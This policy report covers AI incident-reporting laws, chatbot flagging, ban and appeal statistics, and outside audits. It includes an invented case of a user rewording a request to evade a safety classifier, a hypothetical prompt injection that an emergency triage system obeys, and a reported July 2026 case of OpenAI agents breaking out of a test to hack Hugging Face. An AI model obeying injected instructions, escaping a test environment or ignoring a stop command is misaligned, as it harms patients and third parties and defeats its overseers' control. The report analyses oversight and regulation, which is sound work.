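| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that sell a high-risk system under their own name | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | At most 2, 10 or 15 days | On paper since August 2026, with almost no practical effect before December 2027 |
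| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | A serious incident involving their model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Yes. The code is voluntary, but the duty behind it is binding |
| California SB 53 | Companies that train frontier models | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police if a risk to life is imminent | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if a risk to life is imminent | Yes |
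| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | No. Starts January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Office of Suicide Prevention | None, because the report is routine | Yearly | No. Reports start July 2027 |

None of these duties requires a company to count its reports to the police, as Canada's Bill C-34 would.

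### One injury and its deadlines

An invented case shows how the duties apply together. A man in Lyon asks a chatbot how to make a poisonous gas. The company that runs the chatbot also made the model and has signed the EU code. Its classifier flags and blocks three of his requests but misses the fourth, which he has reworded. On 1 March 2027 he uses the answer, and his neighbour is hospitalised with serious lung damage. On 4 March a newspaper reports that the man had used a chatbot. The company's staff see the article, search their records and, on 6 March, find his conversations.

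The code's 15-day limit for serious harm to health starts on 6 March, so the first report is due by 21 March. If the neighbour dies on 12 March, the limit becomes 10 days. On a literal reading, it still runs from 6 March, so the report is due by 16 March, only four days after the death. The company would be wise to report early and add to the report later. If it files on 16 March, its first update is due by 13 April. If it has fixed the safeguard and closed the case by 1 May, the final report is due by 30 June.

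The company doesn't have to report the incident to California or New York. One victim is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and a developer hasn't lost control of its model in any ordinary sense when a user tricks it. If an agent had ignored a command to stop and injured the same neighbour, that single injury could have been enough to require a report. Article 73 doesn't apply either, because a general chatbot isn't a high-risk system.

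The three blocked requests help the company investigate the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that evidence of what led up to an incident is often lost before a company hears of the harm. Flagging a chat can preserve that evidence. Anthropic, for instance, keeps flagged chats much longer than unflagged chats that users delete. If the classifier had missed all four requests and the man had deleted his chat, a company with the same policy might have had little to analyse by April.

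An event involving a high-risk system would unfold differently. In 2028, say, a city's emergency service buys a system from a small software firm to rank text messages requesting an ambulance. A man hides instructions in his message to move it to the front of the queue. A classifier flags the message, but the system follows the instructions anyway, and a woman having a stroke waits an hour and suffers lasting damage.

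On 3 March, the emergency service works out what happened and must tell the firm immediately. The firm has until 18 March to report to the national authority. Article 73 can count from the day the deployer became aware, in which case any delay by the emergency service leaves the firm less time to report. If the service waited until 13 March to tell the firm, the firm would have five days left. The company that made the underlying model may also have to report the injury to the AI Office under the code, once it learns that its model was involved.

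The firm's engineers will want to repair the classifier that afternoon, but Article 73 requires a provider to tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect later study of the causes. The firm should therefore save a copy of the system and call the authority before it changes anything. A sensible regulator would allow the repair the same day, since other patients are still sending messages.

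### What regulators can do with reports and totals

A regulator needs individual reports, not just a total count, to investigate which safeguard failed, order a fix, and warn other companies whose models may have the same weakness.

The case for reporting to regulators does not extend to every flag. The hypothetical service described earlier produces about 1,000 flags a day, nearly all of them wrong. At half an hour per flag, reviewing this one company's flags would occupy more than 60 officials full-time. Banks already report so much that the police follow up on only a small share of it. Sending every flag would also put innocent people's private conversations into government files, and a careless company could bury an important report among thousands of unimportant ones.

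A regulator that hears only about disasters learns of a weakness after someone has been hurt. American pilots and air traffic controllers have reported near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, and NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. AI companies could similarly report the few cases in which a reviewer has confirmed that a dangerous user got past a safeguard, even if nobody was hurt. The report would describe the user's method without identifying the user.

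Referral totals can show trends, but they are a risky way to compare companies. Two companies might each run a companion chatbot with a million users, 1,000 of whom are at risk of suicide. The first company's classifier refers 90% of those at risk and 2% of everyone else to a crisis line. The second's refers 40% and 0.1%. Under SB 243 the first company would report about 20,900 referrals and the second about 1,400, assuming one referral per user. The first would look about 15 times as dangerous, although it referred more than twice as many of the users at risk.

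Real totals will have the same problem. Hanson expects companies to struggle to produce accurate totals, because chatbots often miss vague hints of suicide. A company could even make its figures look better by using a classifier that misses more cases. To make the totals useful, companies would also have to report their number of users and the results of human checks on a random sample of conversations, both flagged and unflagged.

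AB 1988, a California bill that an Assembly committee examined in April 2026, would pause a chat after a user's second credible statement within 72 hours about harming themselves or others, until a human moderator had reviewed it. Companies would report on these pauses each year. The total would be closer to a count of serious cases, because a person would have read each one, but it would still omit anyone the software failed to detect.

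### Filings and enforcement so far

The public can't tell whether any company has filed an incident report under SB 53, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The first official summary, with anonymised totals, is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Few companies train models large enough to be covered by the law, so if the summary mentions only one or two incidents, readers may well guess which companies reported them.

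That summary could list no incidents even in a year when serious ones occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, this did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. That is unsurprising given the law's wording, since there were no reported injuries and the damage was far below $1 billion. But a reporting law that leaves out an AI system's break-in at another company misses the kind of early warning it was supposed to provide. The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

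In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). One useful amendment would be to copy the EU code's rule that a serious cyberattack involving a model must be reported within five days, regardless of the number of victims.

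The known enforcement disputes are more about safeguards than missing reports. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without precautions that its own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the precautions applied only to models that can also work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, alleging that the hack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

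### Who can read a report, and whether the user finds out

California officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. Legislators may receive them with parts blacked out, according to CalMatters (2025). In the EU, authorities must keep information they obtain under the AI Act confidential.

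Confidentiality should make companies more willing to describe their own failures. The Commission has also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. These protections may not reassure a company's lawyers much, because an exemption from records requests doesn't by itself stop an injured person from demanding the company's copy in a lawsuit. Some companies will therefore be tempted to decide that a borderline event wasn't an incident. Regulators should ask them to record those decisions in writing so that an inspector could read them later.

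None of these reporting rules requires the company to tell the flagged user that it has filed a report. How much this matters depends on what the report contains. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of the model, none of which has to identify anyone. A final report under the EU code is more of a concern because it may quote the user's messages, though the company must redact anything that other EU laws protect. In the EU, a user who suspects this has happened can ask the company to say who has received their data.

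A company should replace the user's name with a code in a report unless the regulator needs the name. If it sends the name, it should tell the user on the same terms as after a report to the police.

The victim has at least as strong a claim to know. The neighbour in Lyon might never learn that a chatbot had helped the man who poisoned her, or that its classifier had flagged him three times, and without this information she could hardly sue. The company should tell her that it has reported the incident, and to whom, once telling her would no longer endanger the criminal case.

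Users and victims can also report incidents themselves. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal that is open to the public as well as to developers. The state must review reports from companies, but it only "may" review those from everyone else. Signatories to the EU code must tell users and other outsiders about any channels for reporting incidents directly. The notice a user receives after a flag could easily include a link to the right channel.

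## Checking from outside whether the right people were told

Regulators hear little about ordinary flags, so journalists, researchers and business customers do much of the checking, though they have even less access. They can still judge much of a company's practice without reading anyone's chats, provided the company publishes a few counts and outsiders can test them.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
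|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged users notified | Users who received a notice, divided by all users whom the company restricted because of a flag | The company may count a five-word error message as a notice |
| Time to notice | Hours from the restriction to the notice, for the typical user and for the slowest tenth | An average for typical users hides those who waited months |
| Appeals filed and won | Appeals divided by bans, and reversals divided by appeals | Few people appeal if the notice is vague |
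| Police referrals and their outcomes | Number of referrals, split by what the police did | The police may not tell the company, and a visit without charges may still have prevented an attack |
| Missed cases | Attackers whom the company had flagged but not reported | The company finds only the cases it looks for |

Notices sent by software should be easy to count. According to OpenAI's EU report for 2024, an automated system tracks each account's violations and warns users that they may lose access. But neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main transparency page gives the share of flagged users who receive a notice, or the number of users the company has reported to the police for threats.

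Finding missed cases takes more work. After every serious attack in the news, a company could check whether the attacker had an account. Once a year, it could publish how many attackers had accounts, how many of them it had flagged and how many it had reported. The numbers would be small and incomplete, but this is the only measure in the table that shows the reports a company should have made and didn't.

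### Anthropic's bans and reversals

Anthropic publishes more about appeals than OpenAI does. Its *Platform Security* (2025) covered the second half of 2024, and the company has since released the same three figures every six months.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
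| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold and its reversals about 25-fold. The bans may have become less accurate, the reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or one faulty rule may have banned thousands of people at once. Anthropic doesn't say which. Some of the appeals probably concern bans from the previous period.

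The figures would be much more useful if Anthropic broke down the bans by reason. Anthropic bans people for opening an account from an unsupported country as well as for breaking its usage policy, and a user who really is in an unsupported country has little reason to appeal. If most of the 11.4 million bans were for unsupported locations, readers can learn very little about safety flags from the figures.

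Anthropic reversed 0.37% of its bans in the first half of 2026. Most banned users never appealed, so some of the other 99.63% may also have been wrong. Two hypothetical companies show how misleading a reversal rate can be. Company A sends clear notices and its reviewers recognise 90% of the wrong bans that reach them, while Company B sends vague notices and its reviewers recognise 10%.

| | Company A | Company B |
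|---|---|---|
| Bans | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Bans that were wrong | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 500 | 1,000 |
| Rightly banned users who appeal | 2,970 | 2,400 |
| Bans reversed | 450 | 100 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 13% | 3% |

Company B makes 20 times as many mistakes but reports a much lower reversal rate. Both companies receive about 3.4 appeals per 100 bans, close to Anthropic's real figure, so the appeal rate wouldn't reveal Company B's extra mistakes either.

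Someone who had no part in the original decisions could tell the two companies apart by re-examining 500 randomly chosen bans from each, whether or not the users appealed. That person should find about 5 mistakes at Company A and 100 at Company B. Any company could do this and publish the result without revealing any conversations.

Social media companies reverse far more of their decisions on appeal than Anthropic does. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed through the platforms' own systems since the Digital Services Act took effect. Those decisions include deleted and hidden posts as well as closed accounts, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes or is less willing to correct them.

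### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government requests and for reports of child abuse material, but not for bans, appeals or reversals. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests.

For the previous half-year, OpenAI also published how often it handed over data. It provided data for 146 of 224 non-content requests (65%), 62 of 75 content requests (83%) and one of 10 emergency requests. The emergency figure could mean that the police asked without good reason or that OpenAI was too strict, but ten cases are too few to tell. All these requests came from the authorities, so the figures don't cover cases in which OpenAI's own reviewers decide whether to call the police.

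OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, more than eight times Anthropic's 15,079, but the two services differ too much in size for this to show which one is more careful. Anthropic's breakdown is more useful. The company found 12,614 of its cases by matching uploads against known images, and 2,018 with a classifier that looks for new ones. The classifier's reports deserve closer checking because nobody had previously confirmed that those images were abuse material. Anthropic's published categories add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports unexplained. The gap may be a harmless matter of definitions, but a journalist could reasonably ask about it.

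Both companies also publish EU reports, with the detailed numbers in standard spreadsheets. These numbers can mislead readers who haven't checked the definitions. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings under "suspension", so the suspension totals include people who never lost access. OpenAI also calculates the typical response time for a broad category as the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each contains. If a category had two subcategories, one with 10,000 reports that took an hour each and one with a single report that took 100 hours, the published figure would be 50.5 hours.

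The two companies' EU reports also differ in scope. OpenAI's covers ChatGPT's ordinary chat function. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that Anthropic considers subject to the Act, and the company says the EU's format doesn't always suit a service like its own.

### Tests that outsiders can run

In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They held one conversation about self-harm and suicide and another about eating disorders, and reported harmful answers through OpenAI's form. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI now says in its policy that it will tell people whether it acted on their report, "as appropriate", so the test would be worth repeating.

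Other testers look at the chatbot's answers. For *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), Steel, Owen and Bridgman held long conversations with four popular chatbots and got harmful content in roughly a third of their attempts. When they put one request to all four, Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version and Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it started. Such a test shows what a user sees, but not whether a reviewer later read the conversation or told anyone about it.

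A business customer can test notices in much the same way. It could send the service a few hundred harmless questions of a kind that classifiers often flag, such as virology exam questions, and record which answers carry a label, the reason stated and how long any email takes to arrive. It should ask the provider first, since the flags could count against its account. Nobody should test police referrals by inventing a threat, because that could send armed officers to someone's home and might be a crime.

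Europeans could also combine the results of their GDPR requests. Suppose 200 heavy users of a chatbot asked for their data, and 40 found flags on their accounts that had led to some restriction. If 10 of those 40 had received a notice, the company would have told a quarter of them. Volunteers aren't typical users, and the company may lawfully withhold some records, but it would find even a rough estimate hard to ignore if it had published nothing better.

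### What companies say on their websites

Reading the companies' policies is the easiest check. In November 2026 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published "AI Accomplices? How Three Chatbot Developers Approach Violent Content", by Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor at George Washington University, and Michael Moreno, a former researcher there. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, they searched the websites of Anthropic, Baidu and Meta for the steps that lead from a flag to a call to the police.

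The article's author, Markus Brinsa, writes that Anthropic's policies cover what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, against what threshold, or what happens to the conversations that fall short of it. He complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check how it made the two police reports he discusses, though he doesn't object to either report.

A study of websites can show that a company has promised nothing or made contradictory promises, but not whether it keeps the promises it makes. A company that has careful reviewers but publishes little on its website will look worse than it is. Comparing these three companies is also difficult because Meta releases some models that people can run on their own computers. Meta gets no flags from those conversations, so it has nobody to report.

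### What the EU's database has taught researchers

Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must send their statements of reasons to the European Commission's public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) called the database revolutionary compared with audits and ordinary transparency reports, because it gives researchers something close to raw data on individual decisions. The duty applies to platforms that show users' content to the public, so most flags on private chats never reach the database. The database is still the best evidence of what companies write when a law makes them give reasons to the public.

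*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, less than a quarter of the total. The researchers left out the fields where platforms could explain a decision in their own words, because they looked at a sample and judged those fields uninformative for their questions.

According to the review of later studies in *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), platforms mostly filled in what the law requires but often skipped informative optional details. Some entries also contradicted the platforms' other reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes how Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but no fully automated decisions in the database. Outsiders could spot this without seeing any posts because the companies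 had to report the same information in both places.

The form may be partly to blame for vague reasons. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with platforms' actual rules and found that the categories overlap, so a platform often has several plausible choices. A moderator in a hurry may pick the catch-all category. The study can't show how much of the vagueness comes from the form rather than from unwilling companies. The language models that did the matching also agreed only modestly with the one human who checked them.

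*Record Sufficiency* (2026) checked 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms, against ten questions about what a decision record should preserve. Every published statement records whether the decision was automated. But only five of the 25 recorded that the content was not illegal, and a user who has only broken a platform's own rule would surely want to know that she isn't being accused of a crime. The study examined the database entries rather than the messages users received, which may have included more information. The public entries must omit personal data, so they can never contain the date and the sentence a user needs for an appeal.

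A similar database for chatbots would therefore be good for counting. It should record whether the company told the user, how long that took, whether a person had reviewed the flag and whether a weaker model answered. It would be a poor way to judge the explanations users received, so someone would have to read a sample of the notices to assess their quality.

### Audits, outside appeals and published criteria

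An independent auditor could read that sample and also check cases that nobody will complain about, such as silent fallbacks and threats that reviewers decided not to report. The main objection is privacy, since an audit lets another stranger read people's chats, and most flagged users may be innocent. But much of the work doesn't require reading chats. The auditor can learn how many users received a notice, and how quickly, from the dates of each flag and notice. For the rest, it would be enough to read a few hundred conversations on the company's premises, with names removed. A regulator should choose the auditor, because one who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

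An outside appeals body helps individual users more directly. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, hears disputes about Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms. It made more than 1,500 decisions in its first months and ruled against the platform in over three-quarters of them, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*. However, some users won because the platform never sent the content, according to the centre's own announcement, reprinted in Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. For example, if a platform withheld the content in 60 of 100 cases and lost them all, then lost 15 of the other 40, users would win 75% of cases, but the centre would have disagreed with the platform in only 37.5% of the cases it could examine.

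The main objection to this remedy is missing evidence, especially for closed accounts. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of suspension cases, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content. An AI company would have stronger grounds to refuse, because the content is a private conversation that it may already have deleted. The user could partly solve this by agreeing to share her copy of the flagged messages, if the company confirmed that the copy was genuine. But an appeals body hears only from people who know that something happened to them, so it can't replace an audit.

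Publishing the criteria for police referrals is the least demanding outside check. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* presents a proposal to require chatbot companies to maintain, disclose and follow a policy on users who seem to be planning violence. Human reviewers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats to police, and companies would keep some discretion over worrying messages that aren't clearly illegal. This standard is close to OpenAI's old threshold, so it might not have led to a report before the Tumbler Ridge shooting either. That possibility is a good reason to publish such standards, because people can then argue about them before an attack.

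A company can publish its standard and still keep its classifiers' signals secret, so publishing need not teach dangerous users what to avoid saying, which is the usual objection. OpenAI (2026) already publishes a similar standard for police requests: without valid legal process, it discloses data only if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. Reviewers may not follow a published standard, so the auditor should also read a sample of the cases they chose not to refer.
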